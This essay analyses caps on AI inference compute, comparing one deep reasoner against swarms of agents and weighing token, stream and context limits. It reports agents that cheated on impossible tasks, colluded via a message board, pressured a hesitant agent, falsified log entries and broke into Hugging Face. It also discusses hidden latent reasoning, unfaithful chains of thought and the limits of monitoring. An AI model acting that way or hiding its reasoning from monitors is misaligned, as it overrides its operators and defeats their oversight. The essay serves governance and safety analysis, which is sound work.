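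In his own test, five copies of a small Llama model debated 250 exam questions for three rounds and answered 56.7% correctly. A vote among 16 separate attempts scored 58.1% with 29% fewer tokens. The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Debate made the copies more likely to share a mistake. They were unanimously wrong on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five copies that never communicated.

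Splitting evidence that one agent could read alone was far worse. In another test, five agents each received some of the facts needed to choose among four candidates. After debating, they chose correctly 18% of the time, less than the 25% expected from guessing. One agent with all the facts was right 92.5% of the time and used about a thirtieth of the tokens. Agents running a stronger model would probably share their facts better, but they would still gain nothing from the split.

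### Training a model to lead

The teams in these tests mostly followed fixed instructions about how to divide the work. The Chinese company Moonshot AI instead trained Kimi K2.5, an open model released in January 2026, to decide when to create subagents. It can direct up to 100 of them, with a combined total of up to 1,500 tool calls.

During training, the model tended to do everything itself, so Moonshot first rewarded it for starting subagents and gradually shifted the reward to completing the task. Moonshot measured time in critical steps:

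critical steps = the lead's steps + the steps of the slowest subagent in each round

A subagent therefore saves time only if it shortens the longest path through the job. Measured by the length of that path, Moonshot reported that the swarm reached the same performance as a single agent 3 to 4.5 times faster on wide searches. This speedup is far smaller than the number of subagents.

On BrowseComp, the model scored 60.6 as a basic single agent, 74.9 as a single agent when the software managed its context, and 78.4 as a swarm. A single agent therefore achieved 14.3 of the swarm's 17.8-point improvement. Moonshot did not hold total tokens fixed, so the remaining 3.5 points could come from extra compute.

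### Porting Bun

Teams of agents can be well suited to programming if someone prepares the work carefully. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. He estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. He used about 50 workflows of 16 agents each and ran at most four workflows at once, for a peak of 64 agents.

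Several things made the work divisible:

- The old program already settled what every part of the new one should do, and its 1,448 files could be translated separately.
- Before the translation began, Sumner spent three hours working out rules with Claude for turning Zig patterns into Rust. Agents also made a table of how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Later agents could look up these decisions instead of discussing them.
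- Bun's tests were written in a third language, so they worked unchanged on the new version. They contained over a million individual checks.

For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, two looked for mistakes and a fourth fixed them. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, which made them less likely to repeat the writer's errors. When the first full version produced about 16,000 compiler errors, the software sorted them by component and file and divided them among the 64 agents.

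The first attempt at full scale failed within minutes because agents working in the same folder hid or erased each other's changes. Giving every agent its own copy of the project would have filled the disk, so Sumner banned slow commands and any command that could affect another agent's files. The work then went ahead but too slowly, so he split it among four copies of the project, each shared by 16 agents. A single slow search once held up every agent's access to the disk for minutes.

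According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two days and fixing the compiler errors took about 12 hours. Most of the remaining time went to making the program run and pass its tests on six platforms. Even if more agents had made the translation instantaneous, the project would still have taken nine days, a speedup of only 1.2 times.

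The agents read 5.9 billion new tokens and wrote 690 million. If the model had 100 billion active parameters (Anthropic hasn't published the number), they used an average of about 1.4×10^15 FLOP/s over the 11 days, excluding attention, or about 1/70,000 of the cap. The agents also reused 72 billion tokens of stored text. Reprocessing that text would have multiplied the compute by about 12.

A single agent writing 100 tokens per second would have needed 80 days just to write as much as the team did. At 750 tokens per second, the speed OpenAI advertised for its Ultrafast mode, it would have needed less than 11 days. One very fast agent might have finished in close to the team's time if reading and testing had not slowed it down, and its work would not have conflicted with that of other agents.

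Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and no one ran the same project with a single agent for comparison. However, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found an unreleased version of Bun inside his copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's statement that Anthropic was already shipping the Rust version. The port introduced 19 known bugs, which Sumner says his team has fixed.

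### More researchers or faster ones

Translating a program is easier to divide than research, where no existing version shows what the result should be. Economists have a parameter for how well research divides. In a model that Charles Jones published in 1995, new knowledge appears at this rate:

rate of progress = constant × L^λ × A^φ

L is the number of researchers, and A is the knowledge that already exists. The exponent φ measures whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only ten times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work (Jones called this "stepping on toes").

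If the same researchers, and everything they depend on, run a hundred times as fast, they make a hundred months of progress in one month, whatever the value of λ. Under a cap on the achieved rate, faster researchers are at least as good as more researchers, as long as the hardware can provide the speed. Under a rated cap, Steinhardt's rule implies that a thousand times as many chips can run the researchers a hundred times as fast. Using the same chips for more researchers multiplies progress by 32 if λ is 0.5 and by 251 if it is 0.8. The two uses give equal progress when λ is two thirds.

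No one knows λ well enough to answer this question. The numbers of researchers and discoveries have mostly grown together, so it is hard to estimate λ separately from φ. λ could also be lower for AI agents than for human researchers, because copies of one model may all have the same idea, or higher, because they can share everything they learn.

Forecasts of AI-driven research therefore often specify speed and number of copies separately. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, imagines 200,000 copies of an AI programmer doing the work of 50,000 top human programmers sped up 30 times. Yet AI research advances only about four times as fast, which *AI 2027* attributes to bottlenecks and diminishing returns to programming. A cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would still allow such a workforce. If the model had 100 billion active parameters, each of the 200,000 copies could write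 2,500 tokens per second, more than the fastest specialised hardware provides.

### Are experiments the bottleneck?

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and thinking faster doesn't make a training run finish sooner. A common economic formula describes how far more thinking can replace experiments:

progress = (a × E^ρ + (1 − a) × T^ρ)^(1/ρ)

E is the compute for experiments, T is the amount of thinking and a is the weight on experiments. The value of ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), which is low when each input is of little use without the other. If the weights are equal and experiments stay fixed, unlimited thinking speeds up progress by at most:

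| Elasticity of substitution | Largest possible speedup |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2× |
| 0.67 | 4× |
| 0.83 | 32× |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Amdahl's law is the special case where the elasticity is one half, and experiments correspond to the work that can't be split.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their basic model implied that thinking can easily replace experiments, but a version that allowed for the growing cost of experiments on the largest models implied that it mostly can't. Four companies over ten years provide too little data to choose between these results.

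Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that research in general depends on much more than reasoning, including experiments and equipment, so automating the reasoning alone would bring limited gains. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, expects these other inputs to hold back AI research less. Better researchers can choose more informative experiments, test ideas on smaller models and stop failed runs early. More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. The dispute depends largely on whether results from small models carry over to large ones, because if they don't, researchers still have to run the large experiments.

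In a 2025 thought experiment, Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland imagined three companies that each have 10 million chip-years of compute. The first has 800 ordinary researchers and one week, the second has 4,000 researchers and a year, and the third has 200,000 excellent researchers and 50 years. Someone who expects the first company to achieve far less than the second must think that researchers' time matters a great deal, even when compute is fixed. By the same reasoning, the third should achieve far more than the second.

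The first half of the argument is persuasive, since a week leaves no time to learn from one experiment before designing the next. The second half is weaker, because extra thinking could help much less once a company has enough of it. The example also changes the number of researchers, their skill and their available time at the same time, so we can't tell from it which matters most.

The length of each experiment also affects whether faster thinking or more copies would help more. Suppose an AI researcher thinks for a day and then waits a week for a result. Cutting the thinking to an hour shortens the cycle from eight days to just over seven. Ten copies working at the original speed could run ten experiments at once, if they had enough chips. A cap on inference would not limit the chips used for training runs, but it would count the text that models generate in experiments as well as the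 researchers' own thinking.

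## Is one deep reasoner or a swarm of shallow copies more dangerous?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a machine could surpass human thinking. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

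Each form corresponds roughly to one factor in the accounting identity. The table shows how far an operator could take each form under a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, starting from a model with 100 billion active parameters.

| Form | What the operator increases | What the cap allows | What sets the limit in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Tokens per second in one stream | 500 million | Hardware, at about 2,000 |
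| Collective | Number of streams | 5 million at 100 tokens per second | The cap, or the supply of chips |
| Quality | Active parameters | 5×10^17 in one stream at 100 tokens per second | Training |

Bostrom imagined a mind running 10,000 times as fast as a human one. Using Aguirre's figure of 7 tokens per second for human pace, such a mind would run at 70,000 tokens per second, and the cap would allow about 7,000 streams at that speed. The fastest current hardware reaches about 290 times human pace.

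Quality fits the identity least well because it also depends on training, which a rate cap doesn't limit, and on how long the model reasons, which barely affects the rate. A "deep reasoner" usually means some mixture of speed, quality and long reasoning. The most worrying configuration is probably a swarm of deep reasoners, which fits easily under the cap.

### The case that depth is worse

The argument for fearing a single deep reasoner has three premises: some harmful plans need long chains of dependent reasoning, a fast agent can act before people respond, and people can't read reasoning that stays inside the model.

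The claim about plans has good theoretical support. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) cites a result that planning a series of choices with uncertain outcomes is probably another problem that parallel computation alone can't solve. If so, shallow agents working separately would fail at some plans that one long reasoner could make.

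But agents can also work in relay. If 100 agents each write 10,000 tokens and pass notes to the next, they produce a million-token chain. They lose whatever the notes leave out and finish no sooner than one agent would, but the group's reasoning is no longer shallow. The theorem also concerns the hardest cases, and a plan can do a lot of harm without being the best one possible.

Speed matters most when someone is trying to stop the agent. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* gives the example of a robot hand that needs very little intelligence to win every game of rock-paper-scissors, because it sees the opponent's move early enough to choose the one that beats it.

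Under new rules in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff who receive one of the most severe alerts about a model should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In those 30 minutes, an agent at 100 tokens per second writes 180,000 tokens, or about seven hours of thought at human pace. At 2,000 tokens per second, it writes 3.6 million tokens, or about six days.

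Speed helps an agent less when nobody is watching it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. An OpenAI team had noticed agents exchanging messages in late May, but the company uncovered the wider activity only after a security alert on 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several earlier signs. The agents had about seven weeks, so they had little need for extra speed.

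Speed becomes more important as monitoring improves. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Cerebras measured a 5.6-fold speedup on office tasks. If everything had happened 5.6 times as fast, a day's warning would have shrunk to about four hours.

### How much reasoning can stay hidden

People may be able to read a long chain of reasoning, because an ordinary model has to write down a result from its last layer before it can use that result in further reasoning, as in the cup problem. The KV cache doesn't get around this, because it never sends information back to lower layers.

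Brown-Cohen and his co-authors at Google DeepMind turned this into a measure called opaque serial depth. They break the model's computation into simple operations on one or two numbers, then count the operations in the longest sequence between two readable points where each operation uses the result of the one before. Adding eight numbers counts as three steps, because the computer can add several pairs at the same time.

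For Google's open Gemma 3 models, they calculated a depth of at most 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. A model 27 times as large can therefore do only about 2.6 times as much hidden sequential work. Mixture-of-experts models probably have less hidden depth than models that use all their weights, so a cap that favours them would not increase hidden depth.

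Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a paper from the research group Redwood Research, give a rule of thumb for ordinary transformers:

hidden depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂ width + log₂ context length + 17)

Width is the number of values that represent each token inside the model. Both logarithms are rounded up. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, so with 100,000 tokens of context its hidden depth is about 80 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 6,880. (The two papers count operations slightly differently, so this figure isn't comparable with the ones for Gemma.) If the model reasons for 10,000 tokens, it can do up to 69 million steps in sequence, but at most 6,880 of them come between one readable token and the next.

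Sheffield and colleagues found no open text-reasoning model with a hidden depth above 17,000. Hidden depth has grown slowly in recent years, but it would rise sharply if developers adopted latent reasoning, in which the model feeds its internal state back to its first layer without turning it into a token. With 1,000 latent steps, a model like Llama 3 70B would have a hidden depth of nearly 7 million.

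A latent step takes about as much arithmetic as a written token, so a rate cap limits both about equally. If one latent step can replace several written tokens, the cap gives developers an incentive to use latent steps, which hide the model's reasoning.

Swarms can have hidden depth too. Agents that exchange text add none, however many there are, because every message can be read. If they exchange internal states, the longest chain of unread states across the whole group determines the hidden depth, so the swarm could be as opaque as a single latent reasoner.

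How much of a model's reasoning is hidden can depend on whether people can interpret its intermediate states. In Google's DiffusionGemma, a diffusion model, these states fall between ordinary text and purely internal computation. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), the model's hidden depth is 28.6 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if people can't interpret these states, but only 1.1 times if they can.

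The leading closed models are harder to assess. Sheffield and colleagues note that people can learn much less from GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning than from its predecessors'. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. But the models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times deeper than them. Greater depth might explain why its reasoning is less informative, but nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this.

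We also can't tell from a model's hidden depth whether its written reasoning is honest. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints about the answers in test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned this in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. These models could use a hint without much reasoning, though. Tomek Korbak and colleagues argued the same year that monitoring is most reliable when a task is so hard that the model has to think in writing. If they are right, people are more likely to spot a long, complicated plan than a simple lie.

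### Do long reasoners fail consistently?

Much of the fear of a deep reasoner comes from the idea that it would pursue a harmful goal steadily for a long time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models' failures look like this. They usually gave a model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias reflects the mistakes a model makes every time, and variance reflects how much its answers differ between attempts. Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. It is 0 for a model that always gives the same wrong answer and approaches 1 for a model whose mistakes are random.

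Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Models were more incoherent on questions where they reasoned longer or took more actions. Those questions are usually harder, which could explain the pattern, but when the researchers split the attempts at each question by length, the longer half was still more incoherent, although about as accurate as the shorter half.

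This suggests that the failures of long-running agents will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

However, incoherence can rise while a model improves. Suppose one model's error is 0.30 from bias and 0.10 from variance, and a better model reduces these to 0.04 and 0.06. Incoherence rises from 25% to 60%, but the better model has only a quarter of the total error, and most of the reduction is in consistent mistakes. The tasks also had clear right answers. Hägele and colleagues warn that consistent errors could dominate if developers train a model towards the wrong goal.

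The result applies mainly to reasoning that happens to run long. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because they had more room to correct themselves.

Averaging several attempts reduced incoherence much more, because it divides the variance by the number of attempts and leaves the bias unchanged. Suppose an agent's error is 0.10 from bias and 0.30 from variance, so 75% of it is random. If 16 copies average their answers, the variance falls to about 0.02, and 16% of the remaining error is random. A swarm that votes would make fewer mistakes than one agent, but all the copies would share most of the mistakes that remained.

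### The case that breadth is worse

A swarm is most useful to an attacker who has many targets and needs only a few successes. Suppose an agent takes an hour to try one target and succeeds once in 10,000 tries. Five million agents would succeed about 500 times in the first hour. A single agent working 20 times as fast would take about three weeks, on average, to succeed once.

Swarms also have spare members. If defenders stop 99% of five million agents, 50,000 are still running. When all the copies run in one company's data centres, the company can shut them down together, so this matters much less than it would if someone had copied the model to computers in many places.

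Copies of one model also share its flaws. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of doing something harmful on a given day. If their failures are independent, about ten agents fail every day, and the operator soon notices. If the same situation triggers all of them, all 1,000 fail together on about one day in 100, and none fail on the other days. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but tests would probably miss the shared failure.

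Groups can also behave in ways that none of their members would alone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, describes three kinds of failure. Agents can fail to coordinate even when they want the same thing, come into conflict, or collude against the interests of the people they work for. The report also lists conditions that make these failures more likely, including networks that spread errors and groups that acquire goals or abilities their members lack.

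Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a related argument in *Distributional AGI Safety*, also from 2025. They think human-level general intelligence could first appear in a network of narrower agents with complementary skills rather than in a single model. Safety tests on each agent could then miss the abilities of the network. They propose keeping agents in controlled markets with limited access to the outside world, where operators can check records, track reputations and intervene.

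These were mostly theoretical concerns in 2025. The best objection was that agents often worked together badly, as many tests of teams had found.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a set of cybersecurity tasks. It meant them to work alone, but some found a way to leave messages for one another. In a report for METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,200 agents that used the main message board. About 700 of these agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, where they gained control of servers and obtained some private data.

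Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, so they looked for a way to cheat. They believed the scoring software would check how they had found their answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the software. OpenAI's version of it did not check this, so hundreds of agents acted on the same false belief without improving their scores.

The incident supports several parts of the case for breadth:

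- Agents divided the work and shared discoveries. Wijk and colleagues think that the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.
- Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.
- When one agent hesitated over an action it considered unauthorised, another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first one continued.
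- Of 533 agents that were already active on the board when the attack began, over 90% soon joined it.

The agents showed all three of the failures Hammond describes: they colluded against OpenAI's wishes, got in the way of each other's work and sometimes came into open conflict. A few refused to take part, and some tried to stop the release of private data.

The incident is much weaker evidence about shallow agents. OpenAI says that the main model was highly capable and comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and that agents using a very large amount of reasoning mainly drove the incident. Individual agents made the key discoveries, and hundreds of others then built on them. Nobody ran the same tasks with isolated agents or with a swarm of weak ones, so we can't separate the effect of the number of agents from the effect of their ability.

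The agents also worked without the safeguards OpenAI gives its customers. In a later test on the same kind of task, agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the ordinary ChatGPT instructions and software. This suggests that group size alone doesn't produce such behaviour.

### Can people watch a swarm?

The best reply to the argument that a swarm is more dangerous is that its agents have to communicate, and an operator can record what they write. A swarm that plans in text leaves far more evidence than a single model that plans internally. When OpenAI later ran its monitors on records of the incident, they worked well, but the company had not used them during the test.

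Recording the messages is much easier than understanding them. A person reading one message a minute, eight hours a day, would need about 146 working days to get through 70,000. METR's team also had about 1,300 long transcripts to read and only six days at OpenAI, so it gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) points out that agents running that model had taken part in the incident. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught any.

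The records may also be incomplete or false. About 7% of the transcripts contained at least one entry that an agent had falsified, though the examples the investigators saw were small tests. The agents' messages were full of invented names and abbreviations, and a METR employee quoted by Mother Jones said the swarm had developed its own dialect. Such messages still count as readable by the measure of hidden depth.

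Monitoring also takes compute. If a model a tenth of the size reads everything a swarm writes, it adds about 10% to the compute used. Under Aguirre's definition, a monitor that can block or change an output is part of the computation behind that output, so its work would count towards the cap. An operator running 5 million agents at the cap would have to give up about 450,000 of them to monitor the rest. This would give operators a reason to monitor less.

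People who think one deep reasoner is more dangerous can reply that a strong agent can direct a swarm, making a long plan that many other agents carry out. During the incident, a single agent issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced back to it.

A leader is also a weak point. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped running at the same time, including all the main coordinators that the investigators had identified. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. But the attack had produced little that helped the agents cheat, so losing the coordinators may explain only part of the decline.

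### Which harms need which configuration

In a cyberattack, having many agents helps with finding weaknesses and reaching many victims. But each agent still has to be capable enough to recognise and use a weakness, and the steps of a break-in depend on each other, so a swarm of weak agents would probably find mostly easy targets. Hugging Face faced something worse than a weak swarm, because one capable agent's discovery could reach hundreds of others almost immediately.

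An AI trying to persuade people gains little from writing faster than they read, which is about 5 tokens per second. Under the cap, copies of a model with 100 billion active parameters could together generate 500 million tokens per second, enough to keep 100 million people reading at once. If the model reasoned privately for nine tokens for every one it showed, it could keep only 10 million people reading. Running many copies therefore matters most for influencing a whole population, while quality matters more for persuading one important official.

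Runaway research, in which AI systems improve their successors faster than people can follow, depends on both the speed and number of AI researchers. Fast researchers avoid duplicating each other's work, but having more researchers helps when many experiments can run at once. Bostrom argued that any of his three forms of superintelligence could eventually develop the technology to create the other two, so a lead in one might extend to the others. A rate cap would limit how many copies of a new system could run, but not the quality of its design.

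Long-term planning depends most on quality and reliable memory, and it needs very little compute per second. An agent running at 100 tokens per second would write about 3 billion tokens in a year while using a tiny share of the cap. Extra speed would help it respond to events, but a plan that unfolds over years leaves plenty of time to think.

### Does the cap force a choice?

A cap of 10^20 FLOP/s does not force an operator to choose between one deep reasoner and a swarm. Suppose the leader of a swarm has a trillion active parameters and writes 2,000 tokens per second, which is probably faster than current hardware could run a model that large. It would perform 4×10^15 FLOP/s, as much as 200 ordinary agents with 100 billion active parameters at 100 tokens per second. The choice becomes serious only under a much lower cap:

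| Cap on the achieved rate (FLOP/s) | Ordinary agents without the leader | Ordinary agents with the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 5,000,000 | 4,999,800 |
| 10^18 | 50,000 | 49,800 |
| 10^17 | 5,000 | 4,800 |
| 10^16 | 500 | 300 |
| 4×10^15 | 200 | 0 |

Under a cap on rated capacity, Steinhardt's rule implies that the leader would displace about 900 ordinary agents instead of 200, which is still a tiny fraction of 5 million.

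Under the cap, an operator who wants every agent to be fast has to run fewer of them. Only 250,000 ordinary-sized agents could run at 2,000 tokens per second, but that is still about 200 times as many as used the message board in July.

Aguirre acknowledges part of this problem in Keep the Future Human, where he writes that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent dangerously powerful general AI unless the limit is quite low. He expects the most acute risks from systems that combine high capability, autonomy and generality, and a single agent running at ordinary speed could have all three.

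The cap would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident either. If the model had 100 billion active parameters (OpenAI hasn't published the number) and each of the 1,200 agents wrote 100 tokens per second, together they used about 0.025% of the cap. Even if they also read ten tokens for every one they wrote, they used about 0.3%.

The incident also shows a problem with Aguirre's strict definition of a system, which counts agents together only if they can influence each other's outputs. OpenAI had set up most of these agents to run separately, so it could have reported each one as its own system in good faith. Once the agents found the message board, about 1,200 of them became a single system under this definition, and the people responsible for reporting their compute would not have known.

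## Would limits on tokens per second, concurrency or context length work better?

A limit on tokens per second in each stream would slow down fast agents, which a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s does not do. A limit on the number of streams would shrink swarms. But each of these limits leaves the other quantity free. Suppose one law limits every stream to 50 tokens per second, and another limits each operator to 1,000 streams:

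| What the operator runs | Total tokens per second | Speed limit of 50 | Limit of 1,000 streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million streams at 50 tokens per second | 500 million | Legal | Illegal |
| 250,000 streams at 2,000 tokens per second | 500 million | Illegal | Illegal |
| 1,000 streams at 2,000 tokens per second | 2 million | Illegal | Legal |

An operator with 250,000 fast streams could comply with the speed limit by running 10 million slow ones, and its agents would write as much text in total. An operator with 1,000 streams at 50 tokens per second could make each one 40 times as fast without exceeding the limit on the number of streams.

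### Tokens per second in each stream

A speed limit fits Aguirre's original argument that people can't supervise a system that operates far faster than they do. In Keep the Future Human, he lists a "speed limit" among the controls that chips could enforce. A governor, by default the company that sells the chips, would set a model's maximum speed. He suggests enforcing the limit by restricting which chips may connect to each other, or "by more sophisticated means".

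Restricting connections between chips would be a poor way to limit speed. By Erdil's simple formula, a group of eight H100s could still run Llama 3 8B at about 930 tokens per second, compared with 966 on the number of chips that maximizes speed. Llama 3 70B would slow from 234 to 153. DeepSeek-R1 would not fit in the eight chips' memory, so the restriction would mainly limit model size. It would also do little to limit Cerebras processors, each of which does the work of many ordinary chips.

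The law would also need to set the period over which speed is averaged. A limit of 50 tokens per second, averaged over an hour, allows 180,000 tokens, which a model running at 2,000 tokens per second can generate in 90 seconds. To prevent such bursts, inspectors would have to measure speed over a few seconds.

A speed limit can increase the total amount of text generated, because slower streams waste less of the chips' capacity. By Erdil's formula, 100,000 H100s running Llama 3 70B generate about 280 million tokens per second at the model's top speed, but about 670 million at 88 tokens per second per stream. The limit would also make large models more attractive, since small models could no longer benefit from being faster.

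A limit on tokens per second would hardly affect ordinary chat, because people read about 5 tokens per second and most services already run at 50 to 70. Programmers would lose more, because an assistant that writes 30,000 tokens before it finishes a change takes 10 minutes at 50 tokens per second but 40 seconds at 750. Security teams would have to use slow agents to defend networks, while attackers could ignore the limit.

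### What counts as a token

Developers decide how their software splits text into tokens, so they could get around a limit on tokens per second by redesigning the vocabulary to fit more text in each token. If the average token held one and a half words instead of three quarters of a word, the model could write twice as fast under the same limit. A token limit would also treat languages unequally, because a sentence usually takes more tokens in a language that is rare in the training data. A limit on characters would fix part of this, but it would not limit reasoning that never becomes text.

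Latent reasoning happens inside the model without producing tokens, so a token limit doesn't count it, although a FLOP/s cap does. Developers could avoid a token limit by shifting their models' reasoning into this form, which people can't read directly. This is probably the strongest argument against token limits.

Diffusion models raise the opposite problem, because they write many tokens at once. A model that revises a block of 100 tokens in 20 passes takes only 20 sequential steps. A law could instead limit sequential passes per second, which would count latent steps and treat diffusion more sensibly. At 50 passes per second, this diffusion model would write 250 tokens per second. But a model with 160 layers does about twice as much sequential work per pass as one with 80, so the law would have to count layers too. An inspector would then need to know every model's design in detail.

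### Total tokens per second

A limit on the total tokens per second of all streams would control how much text an operator's agents can write, but not the size of the model that writes it. At 100 tokens per second per stream, a limit of 500 million tokens per second compares with the FLOP/s cap as follows:

| Active parameters | Streams under the token limit | Streams under 10^20 FLOP/s | FLOP/s used at the token limit |
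|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 5 million | 170 million | 3×10^18 |
| 100 billion | 5 million | 5 million | 10^20 |
| 1 trillion | 5 million | 500,000 | 10^21 |

Unlike a FLOP/s cap, which favors small models, a token limit would favor large ones, because an operator would want each permitted token to come from the most capable model. The limit would most harm cheap, high-volume work that small models do well, such as translating web pages or sorting email. If the limit counted tokens read as well as tokens written, an agent that reads ten tokens for each one it writes would use 91% of its allowance on reading.

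The difference between tokens and compute also affects research on inference. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared how many tokens models needed to reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science. Models trained with a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million tokens, about 14 times the 111,300 needed by the other models. But the models trained with less compute were probably also smaller. If both groups followed the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, the smaller models would have had about a third as many parameters and would have used only about 4.5 times as much arithmetic. He acknowledges that this makes tokens an imprecise measure of compute.

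### What developers already measure

Developers already count tokens and limit their customers' use of them. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, collected the limits that developers published in May 2026:

- Anthropic allowed customers on its lowest paid tier 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens per minute. Its highest standard tier allowed 4,000 requests and up to 10 million input tokens.
- OpenAI limited requests and tokens per minute and per day, with separate limits for images and audio.
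- Google set a separate quota for each kind of operation. One example was 5 million input tokens per minute for a model that converts text into numbers for search.

For a model with 100 billion active parameters, processing 10 million input tokens per minute takes about 3×10^16 FLOP/s, or 1/3,000 of the cap. Providers also count hidden reasoning tokens. OpenAI, for example, shows customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, but it reports the number of reasoning tokens and charges for them.

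These limits show that a provider can measure tokens per minute for millions of customers and refuse requests above a set amount. They don't slow individual streams, and OpenAI charges extra for faster ones. They apply per account, so one customer could get around them by opening several. A provider's own agents face only the limits that the provider chooses.

Ansari rated each control against four kinds of adversary (developers, companies that deploy models, users, and people who modify models), each at three levels of ability. Limits on customers' usage were adequate in two of these 12 cases, partly adequate in four, and not applicable in six. None of the 20 controls he studied was adequate against a company that runs the model itself and has the resources of a state. Token counts are therefore good evidence when the provider is honest, but much weaker when the provider is the one being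 inspected.

### The number of simultaneous streams

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, calls the number of copies a key parameter because it affects how much a new model changes the world on the day it is ready. A limit on concurrent streams would control this number directly but leave speed, model size and length of reasoning unrestricted.

The easiest way to adapt would be for agents to take turns using each stream. An operator with 1,000 streams at 2,000 tokens per second could run 40,000 agents at an average of 50 tokens per second each. The software would save an agent's KV cache, let another agent use the stream, and then reload the cache. A single stream could also write the parts of several agents in one text. If the law counted saved agents as well as running ones, it would cover every dormant chat that a customer might reopen.

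A limit of 1,000 streams per company would shut down most consumer services, which have far more customers online at once. The limit would instead have to apply to each customer or goal, and an inspector would need to know which streams work together. In the Hugging Face incident, a limit per goal would not have seemed to apply to the agents until they found the message board.

Aguirre's restriction on connections would not stop such a swarm either. In his scheme, each chip has a list of other chips it may communicate with, or a governor approves each pair. This could cap the size of training clusters, which currently need very fast links between chips. Agents that exchange text can use much slower links. If 1,200 agents each write 100 tokens per second, together they produce about half a megabyte of text per second, which ordinary computers could pass between clusters over a home internet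 connection.

### Context length

A context limit is easy to state, and developers already enforce one in software. It restricts how much earlier text a stream can use directly, which in turn reduces the memory and arithmetic each token needs. It doesn't affect the number of streams or the size of the model, and shorter contexts make streams slightly faster.

An agent can stay within a context limit by keeping searchable notes or deleting old text. Deleting old text even improved DeepSeek-V3.2's performance on web research, so a limit near that model's context length of 128,000 tokens might hardly affect that kind of work. A team of agents can also divide the material. Sixteen agents with 100,000 tokens each can hold 1.6 million tokens between them, although none can compare all of it at once.

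New model designs make it unclear what a law limiting context length should count. DeepSeek-V4 stores much of its context as merged entries, and a linear attention layer keeps no record of individual tokens. A limit on stored bytes would cover both designs, but it would reward better compression, which could fit more text into the same number of bytes.

A limit on context length would most hurt people who need a model to process a long text all at once. A limit of 100,000 tokens, or about 75,000 words, is too short for many court files and large programs. It would also make it harder for a monitoring model to check a long record of an agent's actions, where a suspicious step may make sense only in light of a much earlier one.

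### Sequential tokens per task

A limit on how many tokens a model may write in sequence for a task would control reasoning depth, which a FLOP/s cap barely restricts. With a limit of 100,000 tokens, an operator could still run any number of attempts at any speed. The operator could also end the task after 100,000 tokens and start another from a summary. Whether the second task counts as a continuation of the first depends on how much the summary contains, and there is no obvious threshold.

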